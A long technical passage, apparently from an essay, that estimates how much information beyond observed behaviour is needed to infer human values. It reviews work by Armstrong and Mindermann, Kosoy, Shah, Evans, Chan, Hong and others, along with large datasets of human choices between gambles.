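In the earlier notation, a rule that takes the mechanism z as input limits K(p,R | π\*, z). It limits the extra bits only if the shortest program for the policy has the same useful structure as the mechanism.

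### Asking the person

A machine that has only the policy can still ask questions, because the policy includes what the person would say in reply. Let q(s,a) be a fixed form of words that asks how good it would be to take action a in situation s, on a scale from −100 to 100. Let c be the conditions under which the person hears it, such as a quiet room, a good night's sleep and a day to think. The rule sets R(s,a) to whatever number the person would give. A short program can look up the answer for every action in a finite list of situations, so

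K(R | π\*) ≤ ℓ(c) + ℓ(q) + O(1),

where ℓ(c) and ℓ(q) are the lengths of the conditions and the question. If these fill 500 characters between them, the total is 4,000 bits plus a constant, however many situations are on the list. Attaching the indifferent planner, which takes a constant number of further bits, completes the decomposition. That planner is no use as an account of the person's errors, but the machine needs only R.

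The words in the question don't need definitions, because the person answering it knows what "good" means. The conditions take more care, because the machine has to pick out entries in the policy where the person really is rested and has heard the relevant facts. The machine can get those facts from its knowledge of the world, which it needs for any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can "simply" use people's own assessments of their rationality. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the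 other side. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a decomposition contains information about whoever made it, including their culture, personality, past and how the issue was presented to them.

Specifying whose judgment to use, and how and when to ask for it, may take little information. If the machine has everyone's policy, picking one judge out of 8 billion people takes log2(8 × 10⁹), or about 33 bits, picking one of a million ways of asking takes about 20, and picking the minute of an 80-year life at which to ask takes about 25. The total is about 78 bits, which is less than ten typed characters at 8 bits each.

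These figures assume that one choice covers every case. If the right judge and the right wording varied from case to case with no pattern, specifying them for 10,000 cases would take about 530,000 bits, even without specifying the minute. Disagreement between people therefore adds many bits only if no single judge, or simple way of combining judges, gives acceptable answers in every case.

That condition may well fail. The bound applies to whatever the person would say, which may be wrong. Suppose the list contains a million questions and 1 per cent of the answers are mistaken, with no pattern to the mistakes. Specifying which answers to correct takes about 81,000 bits, and each correct number takes nearly 8 more, for a total of about 157,000 bits. If the mistakes have a pattern, for example that smokers underrate their health, one sentence might be enough to correct them all.

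Defenders of short rules can also argue from the definition of the intended decomposition. It has to fit considered human judgement, which is presumably what certain people would say under certain conditions. If anyone can spell out those conditions, the questioning rule returns the intended decomposition, and the extra bits are at most about the length of that description. Armstrong and Mindermann count this approach among the past failures. They mention reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree, and call all such proposals underdefined and disputed.

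Christiano is pessimistic about inferring goals from behaviour, but he has proposed an extreme version of the questioning rule, in which a simulated person deliberates in a virtual environment for a very long time and then writes down a utility function for a machine to pursue. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, objects that the simulation would take so much computation that building a machine with such a goal probably isn't feasible. That would be a serious defect in a design, but it wouldn't lengthen the rule, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time.

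### Biases that people would give up

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggests two reasons why people call something a bias rather than a value. First, they would be happy to lose it. Shah says he would accept a well-designed change to his own mind that removed his biases. Second, a bias appears in many situations where the person wants very different things.

The first criterion relies on a second-order preference, and a machine with the policy can look up whether someone would accept the change. Shah admits that "well-designed" hides a lot of complexity. He also points out that when people's words and actions conflict, their actions may be the better guide to their values. For example, someone who says he would gladly lose his taste for trashy novels may only be embarrassed about it.

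Shah is more interested in the second criterion. In his description of how it could work, an observer watches someone carry out n tasks and explains them all with one planner and n reward functions. The best planner is the one that leads to the simplest reward function, on average, for a task the observer hasn't seen yet. If a man puts off his taxes, packing and Christmas shopping until the last minute, a planner that procrastinates explains all three and will probably explain the next task too. Without that planner, the observer has to add a preference for doing things at the last minute to every reward function.

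This criterion rules out two of the degenerate pairs. In the greedy pair, the reward function for each new task copies what the person does in it, so it never gets simpler. The indifferent planner ignores the reward function, so it can't turn a new goal into new behaviour. But if the planner and the reward functions are both negated, they explain every task as well as the originals do. Shah suggests breaking this tie by assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational on simple tasks, which adds one sentence to the rule.

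Values can also recur across very different goals. Someone might tell the truth at work, at home and at cards, and an observer using only the second criterion would assign that honesty to the planner, along with procrastination. Adding the first criterion would correct this, because most honest people wouldn't agree to lose their honesty. The two criteria are therefore more useful together, and a sentence that combines them is still short.

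The method also needs someone to divide life into tasks. Shah says it is less clear what to do when the observer has one policy for all human behaviour and wants to infer all human values. He offers two possible answers. One is to assume that people make plans in a hierarchy, which would bring back separate tasks. The other is to assume that they do as well as their limited time and brainpower allow, which would leave only the reward function to infer. He finds both unsatisfying and calls them hacks. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the second assumption could redefine many biases as optimal in our ancestors' environments, but only if human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

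### Goals that take skill to reach

Kosoy thinks behaviour can reveal goals without being divided into tasks. In her research overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she rules out the greedy decomposition by asking how hard it would be for a simpler agent to do as well.

Suppose a candidate reward function is R and the person's beliefs about the world are ζ. The score of this explanation is

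g(R,ζ) = min K(π′) − K(R) − D(ζ).

The minimum is over all policies π′ that would earn at least as much reward as the person does, judged by the beliefs ζ. K(R) penalizes complicated goals, and D(ζ) penalizes beliefs that depart from a standard, simplicity-based starting point. A high score means that any policy that does as well at R takes much longer to describe than the goal and beliefs do. The policy's overall goal-directedness is its highest score across all choices of R and ζ, and the R that gives this score is the inferred goal.

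The degenerate decompositions do badly on this test, as the following table shows. It leaves out the charge for beliefs.

| Candidate reward function | Shortest policy that does as well as the person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rπ, copied from the policy | The person's own policy, K(π) bits | About 0 |
| 0 for everything | Any policy, a few bits | About 0 |
| −Rπ | Almost any other policy, a few bits | About −K(π) |
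| R, which the person pursues with skill | A long one | Well above 0 |
| −R | Doing nothing, a few bits | About −K(R) |

The last two rows matter most because a plain preference for short decompositions can't distinguish R from −R. Suppose someone loves their children and looks after them well. Doing nothing would help the children less and harm them more than this person's behaviour does, so the goal of harming them gets a negative score. The measure separates R from −R because it includes the assumption that people are better at getting what they want than some very simple policy. This assumption is normative, but it takes very little space to describe.

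A program that plays perfect chess by searching every continuation is hardly longer than the rules of the game. If the person's beliefs are simply that they are playing chess, then even a grandmaster scores close to zero for wanting to win. Kosoy's first version therefore penalizes policies for running time and memory as well as length. The time penalty is logarithmic, so a search through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much as n bits of program. If perfect play required searching 10⁴⁰ positions, the penalty would be about 133 bits, which is enough to give a good player a positive score. She later realised that the version without these penalties also works in her general setting, because the standard beliefs there combine every environment that a program could simulate, and no program can act perfectly on them.

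This matters for the extra bits because a rule has to be a program that finishes, and K is uncomputable. The version that penalizes time and memory use is too slow to use in practice, but for a finite list of situations, a program could in principle check the candidates and return the one with the best score. That program would need little more than the definition of the score.

*PreDCA*, an online explanation of a safety protocol that Kosoy based on these ideas, gives another form of the measure, which replaces the length of the shortest equally good policy with the share of random policies that do at least as well. If one in a billion does, the person scores about 30 bits minus the length of the reward function. The score depends on how one draws the random policies. Suppose someone turns left at each of a thousand junctions. If all policies are equally likely, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ turns left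 every time, which gives 1000 bits. A reward for turning left might take 20 bits to state, so this person would score 980 for doing something that needs no skill. If the random policies come from random programs instead, the 1000 bits fall to about 20 by the coding theorem, and the score is roughly zero.

### Errors that look like goals

Ruling out absurd goals is easier than separating a particular error from a particular value, as the anchored bidder in the chocolate auction shows. If the bidder only wants chocolate at a good price, a program that bids €40 for milk and €30 for dark does at least as well and is about as long as the reward function. If the bidder also enjoys naming a price near the last number they heard, the program and the reward function both get longer by about the same amount. Both readings score close to zero, so the choice of programming language could decide between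 them.

In more complicated cases, the measure can favour the wrong answer. Suppose a shopkeeper is good at making money but pays too much whenever a supplier opens with a high price. Stating the goal of profit takes 1,000 bits, and a program with all her skill takes 10,000 bits. A less skilful program that ignored opening prices would avoid her losses, so it might match her profits with 9,000 bits. The goal of profit then scores 9,000 − 1,000 = 8,000.

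We now add the goal of paying close to the opening price, which takes 100 bits to describe, and make it important enough to outweigh the lost profit. To do as well as she does, a program must now have all her other skills and also copy this habit, which takes about another 100 bits, so it needs 10,100 bits in total. The score is 10,100 − 1,100 = 9,000, so the reading in which she likes to overpay does better on this measure.

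Because Kosoy's measure also infers beliefs, the error could be in the shopkeeper's beliefs instead. The shopkeeper may think a high opening price is a sign of quality. If that belief also takes 100 bits to describe, this reading scores 9,000 too, and the measure needs evidence from other situations to break the tie.

Kosoy gives an example of how such evidence could help. A patient wants whichever pill works and initially believes in homeopathy. A controlled trial then favours the conventional pill. When in a hurry, the patient still takes the homeopathic pill, but with time to think, the patient realises what the trial shows and takes the conventional one. If the patient were nearly always in a hurry, a simple count of choices would suggest a preference for homeopathy, but the goal that fits the choices in both situations is to take the pill that works.

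This rule would catch errors that disappear when people think, but anchoring may not be one of them. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and it is hard to believe that anyone took those digits as evidence of quality.

The penalty for complicated goals causes another problem. Suppose somebody takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket of mixed produce. In the random-policy version of the measure, "red things" scores higher than a list of the four items because it explains the choice equally well and is shorter. That seems right, unless the person was following a recipe that called for those four items. Similarly, "keep certain brain chemicals at a high level" might fit a great deal of human behaviour in far fewer bits than an accurate description of friendship,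 curiosity and justice. The longer description scores higher only if it makes the person's behaviour harder for a random policy to match, by more bits than it adds in length. Many people would reject the shorter goal if a machine offered to pursue it for them, but the measure treats their objection only as one more piece of behaviour to explain.

Christiano also doubts that the highest-scoring goal would be satisfactory. He asks what the method would infer from the decisions of a committee, where the right answer seems to be some bargain among the members. Kosoy replies that if the members cooperate efficiently, their decisions are the best ones for some weighted sum of their goals, and the method can recover that sum. Christiano answers that real committees haven't reached an efficient bargain, so one would have to work out what they would agree to after further reflection. The same difficulty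 arises for one person with conflicting desires.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a limit that applies even without such conflicts. A person's goal can presumably be inferred almost perfectly only as their goal-directedness approaches infinity, but an infinitely goal-directed person would already act optimally and have no errors to correct. With finite goal-directedness, mistakes in the inferred goal might cancel what a machine gains by pursuing it better. Kosoy conjectured that the goal is essentially unique in the ideal case, then added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

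Other researchers doubt that behaviour could settle the matter even in principle. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a related measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which depends on how well one can predict an agent's decisions by assuming it optimises a given utility function. In one of their examples, a mouse that runs towards cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese within five minutes or an end to its hunger. They also point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting it, so wandering at random looks the same as searching.

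Kosoy's measure can deal with some of this. With no cheese in the maze, the shortest policy does as well as any other, so the goal of getting cheese scores below zero. Adding "within five minutes" makes the goal longer, so it raises the score only if it makes the mouse's behaviour harder to match by more than the added length. But in a world where getting cheese and ending hunger always go together, the measure can separate wanting one from wanting the other only by choosing the shorter description.

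Looking inside the agent may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is only a limited reason to doubt rules that look for goals in a mechanism. The weights determine what each network does, so running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task each had learned.

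Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measurements show only how well a system fits the model chosen for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent pursues it optimally, generalises perfectly to new environments and lets the observer see everything and design the tests. The paper considers these conditions unlikely to hold for language model agents, and people don't pursue their goals optimally either.

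The rule can still be short. Choosing one of a thousand candidate models before measuring anything takes about 10 bits if the same model works for everyone, and about 10 bits per person if it doesn't.

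## Theorems and simulations that assume a little structure

Choosing a model from a list takes few bits, but the right model has to be on the list. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually write down a small family of planners, assume the person's planner belongs to it, and work out the rest from what the person does. Their theorems and simulations show how much such a short assumption lets them infer.

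### 321 unknowns and 20 observations

Economists have counted how much behaviour leaves open. In the models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reviews, a person moves between states and chooses an action in each one. Her choices depend on her rewards, her beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount factor, which is a single number for how much she cares about the future. With |S| states and |A| actions, this makes

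1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknown numbers, while her policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1).

For 10 states and 3 actions, the unknowns are 1 discount factor, 20 rewards and 300 beliefs, or 321 in total. The policy consists of 20 numbers. The formula overcounts the beliefs, because the probabilities of the ten next states must add up to one. Correcting for this leaves 270 beliefs and 291 unknowns. The formula also treats one action in each state as a baseline with a known reward. Without the baselines, there would be 30 rewards to find.

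The rational expectations assumption replaces all the separate beliefs with the true probabilities, which an analyst can estimate from records of what happened. If the analyst also fixes the discount factor, only the 20 rewards remain unknown, and the 20 numbers in the policy determine them exactly. Stating the assumption as "People know how likely each outcome is" takes about 300 bits, compared with 2,100 bits to list 300 beliefs at 7 bits each.

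That sentence saves so much because it rules out a class of errors. Under that assumption, a man who buys lottery tickets because he thinks he will probably win would be classified as someone who enjoys buying lottery tickets. An analyst can instead assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. The review describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred what they believed about where to serve. The review found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly.

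Rewards that fit the same behaviour can favour different actions when circumstances change. Suppose a woman turns left at a junction because the bakery is on the left. A reward for reaching the bakery explains her route, and so does a reward for turning left. If the bakery moves to the right, a machine pursuing the second reward will still turn left. The review cites a proof that watching someone in two environments, where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, determines her rewards up to a constant. A complete policy covers both environments, so this ambiguity does not increase the number of extra bits, provided she plans as the model assumes.

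### Doughnuts on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for false beliefs and one systematic error, hyperbolic discounting. Under this discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k varies from person to person.

Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a vegetarian meal at a café is worth 20. From home, the doughnut is 3 steps away and the meal is 6. Their discounted values are 10/4 = 2.5 and 20/7 ≈ 2.9, so the walker sets off for the café. Her route passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut's discounted value is 10 and the meal's, now 3 steps away, is 20/4 = 5, so she goes in. A "sophisticated" planner foresees this and may take a longer road that avoids the shop, while a "naive" planner doesn't foresee it.

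The method calculates how probable the observed route would be under each combination of tastes, beliefs, discount rate, random noise and type of planner. In one test, the walker ended up at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three, but the method gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

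Evans and colleagues compared these answers with human judgement, which is also the standard for the intended decomposition. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54 per cent) thought the walker preferred the café, a majority that could easily be due to chance. Another of their experiments gives better support. In it, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker liked the café, then saw her either stop for a doughnut or take the long way round. Both groups rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the most plausible explanation.

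A simplified program for the naive planner takes about 500 characters, or 4,000 bits at 8 bits per character. It leaves out the map of the town and relies on functions built into the programming language. But it includes the crucial judgement that the walker's undiscounted tastes are her values and the extra pull of a nearby doughnut is an error. Someone who thought the craving at the shop door showed what she really wanted could predict the same routes. Her tastes, her k and her type of planner add nothing to the 4,000 bits when the method can infer them from her behaviour.

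When people had no information about what the walker knew or liked, many explained the doughnut trip by saying that she hadn't heard of a nearer branch or that she preferred the farther one. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation. Her route fits all three explanations, so telling them apart would require observing more trips or asking her.

### Learning the planner from data

Someone had to specify which error that method should look for. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner as well. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah's second criterion for a bias rests on the same idea.

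This wasn't enough, because a reversed planner with reversed rewards would fit equally well. They tried two further assumptions. One was that people are close to rational, so training could start from a network that imitated an optimal planner. The other was that the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The researchers used 8,000 examples of behaviour from each of twelve simulated walkers. One walker planned optimally. Five others each had one bias: naive discounting, sophisticated discounting, short-sightedness, or overconfidence or underconfidence about where a move would lead. The remaining six were the same walkers with random noise added. The score in the table is the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum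 possible.

| How the method models the walker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 67.0 |
| Network trained to imitate a noisy planner that favours better actions | 79.7 |
| Planner learned from 7,000 grids with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6 |

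The bottom row shows the failure one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. After the walls had changed, the planner and rewards learned without the optimal start together predicted 72 per cent of the optimal walker's moves, compared with 64 per cent for those learned with it. But the version without the optimal start had learned almost nothing useful about the walker's true rewards.

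The two assumptions that worked differ greatly in length. At least half the squares in each grid were open, so specifying which seven of them carried rewards takes at least 34 bits. For 7,000 grids this comes to about 236,000 bits, not counting the sizes of the rewards. An optimal planner for such a grid is a short program, and the instruction to start from it is one sentence. Yet using the shorter assumption lowered the score by only three points. With real people, a sentence could also replace the list of known rewards if experimenters set the tasks and the machine could assume that people wanted what they were told to pursue.

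The learned planners were imprecise. For the optimal walker, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1, while the planner learned from known rewards scored 86.9. The exact calculation also scored above 96 for four of the five biased walkers without noise, although it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work so well here because a walker who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, however odd the route. But the same calculation scored only 8.7 for a walker whose only flaw was random noise. An error model can therefore be wrong about several biases and still score well, but score very poorly when it ignores a simpler kind of error.

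### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a bias can make a person's values easier to infer, provided the observer models the bias correctly.

One of their examples is a simulated driver merging into traffic. The observer starts with four equally likely reward functions, so it needs 2 bits to identify the right one. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever her rewards are, so her behaviour supplies less than 0.01 bits. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot, so her behaviour supplies 1 bit. The behaviour of a driver who plans five steps ahead supplies 0.8 bits.

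Random noise in choices can help too. Someone who always takes the better of two options reveals which one is better, but not by how much. In the standard model of noisy choice, she takes the better option 73 per cent of the time when it is better by 1 unit and 88 per cent of the time when it is better by 2, so an observer can infer the size of the difference from how often she takes it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases noisy choices fully identify the rewards, while perfectly rational choices reveal nothing about them.

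They also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. At the best of the many settings tried, every kind except one revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. Many other settings made inference worse. The result shows that irrational behaviour can contain more information about rewards, but not that human irrationality usually does.

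The exception was a model of loss aversion, and it raises a separate problem. In the model, a person plans using f(r) in place of each reward r, where f is a function that exaggerates losses. As the paper notes, a person whose true reward was f(r) would plan the same way. Someone who gives losses too much weight by mistake therefore behaves, in every possible environment, exactly like someone who really does mind them that much. The paper treats r as the true reward because its simulation defines it that way. For a real person, someone would have to supply the bit of information that distinguishes the mistake from the value.

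### The cost of a wrong error model

Chan and colleagues also gave the observer the wrong model. When it assumed that a systematically biased person was merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than its starting guess. For example, a walker who plans only a few steps ahead takes a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. An observer that assumes she is rational but noisy concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

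An approximate model was often good enough. Identifying the right kind of irrationality, even with the wrong strength, often gave much better results than assuming noise. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than leaving short-sightedness out. Picking one of eight kinds takes 3 bits, so if a rough strength is enough, the correction takes very few bits. The program that defines the eight kinds is longer, but it only has to be written once.

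Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the error model has to be in general. They measured its inaccuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is itself a description length. It is the average number of extra bits per choice needed to record a person's choices in a code designed for the assumed model instead of the true one.

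Their first theorem is discouraging. For any assumed model, any set of observed choices and any positive margin, however small, some possible human policy differs from the model by less than that margin but leads to inferred reward parameters whose squared distance from the true ones is more than half the largest possible. A model can therefore compress someone's choices almost perfectly and still give a machine a badly wrong estimate of what they want.

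The proof works for continuous actions, such as steering angles, and changes the policy only at the exact actions in the data. A thousand recorded angles take up almost none of the full range, so the policy hardly changes overall, but the observer has only those angles. The paper argues that a real bias is unlikely to affect only the recorded angles, since it would normally affect neighbouring ones as well.

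Their second theorem excludes these sudden changes. It requires the logarithm of each choice probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means the probability has a single peak and falls off at some minimum rate, c. The expected squared error in the rewards is then at most 2/c times the average divergence. If the divergence is 0.01 in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.014 bits per choice, and c is 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.04. If c is 0.005, the limit is 4, which may be too large to be useful.

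Hong and colleagues describe the condition as natural. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't make them switch. But they also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and the sophisticated walker may violate it too. Suppose the only doughnut shop is on the short road to the café. If she hardly likes doughnuts, she takes the short road. If she likes them more, she takes the long road to avoid temptation. If she likes them even more, she takes the short road again and buys one. As her liking for doughnuts grows, the probability that she takes the short road falls and then rises, so it doesn't have a single peak.

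In experiments with gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the rewards. One experiment used a bias derived from real players' behaviour.

The theorems assume that the correct human model would pick out a single reward function. They therefore show how accurate an error model has to be once someone has decided what counts as error, but they don't estimate how many extra bits that decision takes.

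### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone discover what is good for them, as when a film fan tries different genres. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed them.

Their weaker assumption is that the person has "no regret" in the long run, meaning that the average gap between what they get and what the best fixed option would have given them shrinks towards zero. Under this assumption, a very simple method guarantees a limit on a machine's loss. After each choice, it scores the option just chosen 1 and all the others 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total loss over 10,000 choices is at most 100, a machine that follows these scores loses at most 101.

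This is the greedy reward function again, updated after every choice. The guarantee holds because the machine copies the person one step behind, and the person eventually does well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much more under this assumption. For example, someone who orders tea every day might like only tea or might like everything on the menu equally. Whatever rewards the observer infers will be far from the true ones in at least one of these cases, no matter how many days the observer watches.

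The observer can infer much more under a stronger assumption, that the person always chooses with noise, favours options that currently seem better, and has reward estimates that approach the truth. The observer can then infer the differences in reward by counting how often the person chooses each option and taking logarithms. If the long-run shares are 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the noise parameter β is 1, the first option is worth ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25 more than the second, and the second ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69 more than the third. The paper proves a limit on the total error in the inferred rewards, and if the person learns reasonably fast, the average error shrinks towards zero. The limit is weak when the person rarely chooses some of the options.

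The observer has to know β. If β were 2, the same shares would imply differences half as large. Recording β to two decimal places might take 10 bits, so this assumption is short too. The observer also has to assume that mistaken estimates correct themselves, and so would conclude that someone who still overrates an option after 50 years likes it.

Confirmation bias can cause such lasting errors. Biechy and colleagues simulated it in users choosing among four options. After 1,000 choices, the biased user's total loss was 17 times that of an unbiased user, because many biased users settled permanently on an inferior option. A machine that assumed these users had learned from experience would infer that they liked that option best.

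They prove that a user who misreads outcomes at fixed rates can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled environment. This bias is simpler than confirmation bias. In simulations of it, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices guessed the user's type correctly 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. It is still unknown whether passive observation can expose confirmation bias.

In the simulations of confirmation bias, intervening by making one option fail repeatedly let an observer guess the user's type correctly about 95 per cent of the time. This took 16 rounds if the observer forced the user to keep choosing that option, and 27 if the user chose freely. The mathematical upper bound for the forced version was 260 rounds.

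The same test can be useless for fixed misreading. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forcing a failure won't distinguish them from an unbiased user, because both see the failure and behave the same way. Forcing successes ought to work better, since the biased user would miss some of them. An observer therefore needs some idea of which bias to look for before choosing a test. Biechy and colleagues also consider 16 forced failures in a row far too disruptive for real users.

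### Whether real people belong to the family

Chan and colleagues say they simulated people instead of recruiting them because nobody has a real person's true reward function to check the answer against. Experimenters who asked people to state their reward functions would have to assume which errors affected the replies. In a simulation, the experimenters write both the planner and the rewards, so they know the right answer and can make sure that the family of planners includes the one they wrote.

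A small assumption is enough under those conditions. One could enlarge the family of planners to cover real people, whose errors nobody has written down in advance. This needn't add extra bits, because a program that generates a million planners may be hardly longer than one that generates eight, and if the policy is enough to identify the right planner, nobody has to specify it. Extra bits are needed when several planners in the family explain the same policy with different rewards. This is more likely in a larger family, and a family of all possible planners includes every degenerate one. The neural network in Shah's experiment was already flexible enough to fail in this way on a 14 × 14 grid. Starting from an optimal planner fixed the problem, but most of the simulated walkers were close to optimal.

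The extra bits would add up if people planned differently in different kinds of decisions and each kind left its own unrelated set of candidates. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because people use rules of thumb that suit particular situations. Each of their simulated walkers used the same planner in every grid.

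## How complex models of human choice need to be

Large records of real choices give some indication of how complex a model must be to predict people's behaviour about as well as any model can, and so how large an error model must be to reproduce that behaviour. Simulated walkers can't show how many different planners are needed to model real people, because they use whatever planner the researchers write for them.

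### What a parameter costs

Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, researchers measure description length with practical codes. A two-part code describes a model, then uses it to describe the data. If the model gives probability q to the choice a person makes, recording that choice takes −log2 q bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of one half and about 0.15 bits at 90 per cent. A more detailed model takes more bits to describe but usually reduces the bits needed for the data, so the best model is the one with the shortest total description.

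A parameter needs only as much precision as the data can support. With n choices, the uncertainty in an estimate is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so recording the estimate takes about log2 √n bits, or half of log2 n. A model with k parameters then costs

(k/2) log2 n

bits, plus the length of its formula. For a million binary choices, log2 n is 19.9, so 5 parameters cost about 50 bits and 2,000 parameters cost about 19,900. The larger model has to save the difference on the choices themselves, which comes to about 0.02 bits per choice. That is a little more than a well-calibrated model gains by going from 75 to 76 per cent accuracy.

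With only 10,000 choices, the larger model would have to save 1.3 bits per choice, which is impossible because a binary choice never needs more than 1 bit. The number of bits needed to describe the parameters grows with the logarithm of n, the number of choices, while the number of bits saved grows in proportion to n. With enough choices, including any real regularity therefore shortens the total description, however slight the regularity is. How complex a model of human choice needs to be thus depends on how much behaviour it has to cover.

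A prequential code measures description length without counting parameters. The sender and the receiver start with the same learning program, which predicts each choice from the earlier ones. Suppose the program estimates the probability of a safe gamble as (s + 1)/(t + 2) after seeing s safe choices out of t. If somebody picks the safe gamble three times in a row, the program gives those choices probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. These multiply to 1/4, so the three choices take 2 bits instead of 3. The receiver can work out the parameters by running the same program, so the sender never has to state them. They still add to the code length, because the program predicts poorly before it has learned them. This method suits neural networks, whose parameters are often so redundant that counting them exaggerates how complex the networks are.

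### Ten thousand gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks to find the best version of each type of theory. Expected utility theory, for example, multiplies the utility of each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. The network could learn any curve from payoffs to utilities but had to keep that formula. The accuracy in the table is the percentage of pairs for which the model correctly predicts which gamble most people chose.

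| Model | What the networks can adjust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | How much each payoff is worth | 81.41 |
| Prospect theory | Also how much weight each probability gets | 82.33 |
| Mixture of theories | Two payoff curves, two probability curves, and when to use each | 84.15 |
| Unconstrained network | Everything | 84.81 |

One learned curve comes within 3.4 points of a network that can use any pattern, and none of 21 other well-known theories outperformed prospect theory. But most of the remaining improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which the simpler theories do not allow.

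The mixture achieves nearly all of that improvement with familiar parts. It has two payoff curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses extra weight. It also has two probability curves, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people will choose the better gamble. The four curves are short to describe, but the two neural networks that set their mix for each pair of gambles also add to the model's length.

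When trained on only as many gambles as earlier studies had used, the networks predicted less accurately than theories written by people. They overtook those theories only with more data, and Peterson and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple. An earlier paper, *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), shows how useful a simple theory is when data are scarce. Its networks learned first from artificial choices generated by psychologists' models, then from small sets of real choices, and set records on two benchmarks. In a prequential code, this pretraining saves bits on the early choices, which an untrained network would predict badly.

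Accuracy alone doesn't show how much room there is for a better model, since people given the same question give different answers. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore measure a model's "completeness":

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error).

The naive error comes from a crude rule such as guessing at random. The irreducible error is what remains after the best possible prediction from the same information. It was estimated with a lookup table of the average answer to each question.

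In one of their datasets, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. Predicting the expected value of each lottery gave a mean squared error of 103.81, and the lookup table gave 65.58. A four-parameter version of prospect theory gave 68.43, so it was 92 per cent complete. The students gave 8,906 answers, so each parameter takes ½ log2 8,906 bits, and all four take about 26 bits.

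The lotteries were an easy test, so this is weaker evidence for short models than it looks. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, fitted a three-parameter version of prospect theory to artificial data. The answers were random, except that each had to lie between the lottery's two prizes and a better lottery had to get a higher value. Even so, the theory's average error was only 28 per cent of the error from using expected values. It would have fitted almost any sensible behaviour on two-outcome lotteries. On six-outcome lotteries the figure rose to 83 per cent, so a good fit there would be much stronger evidence. The formula (k/2) log2 n ignores this difference in flexibility, but more exact codes add a term for it.

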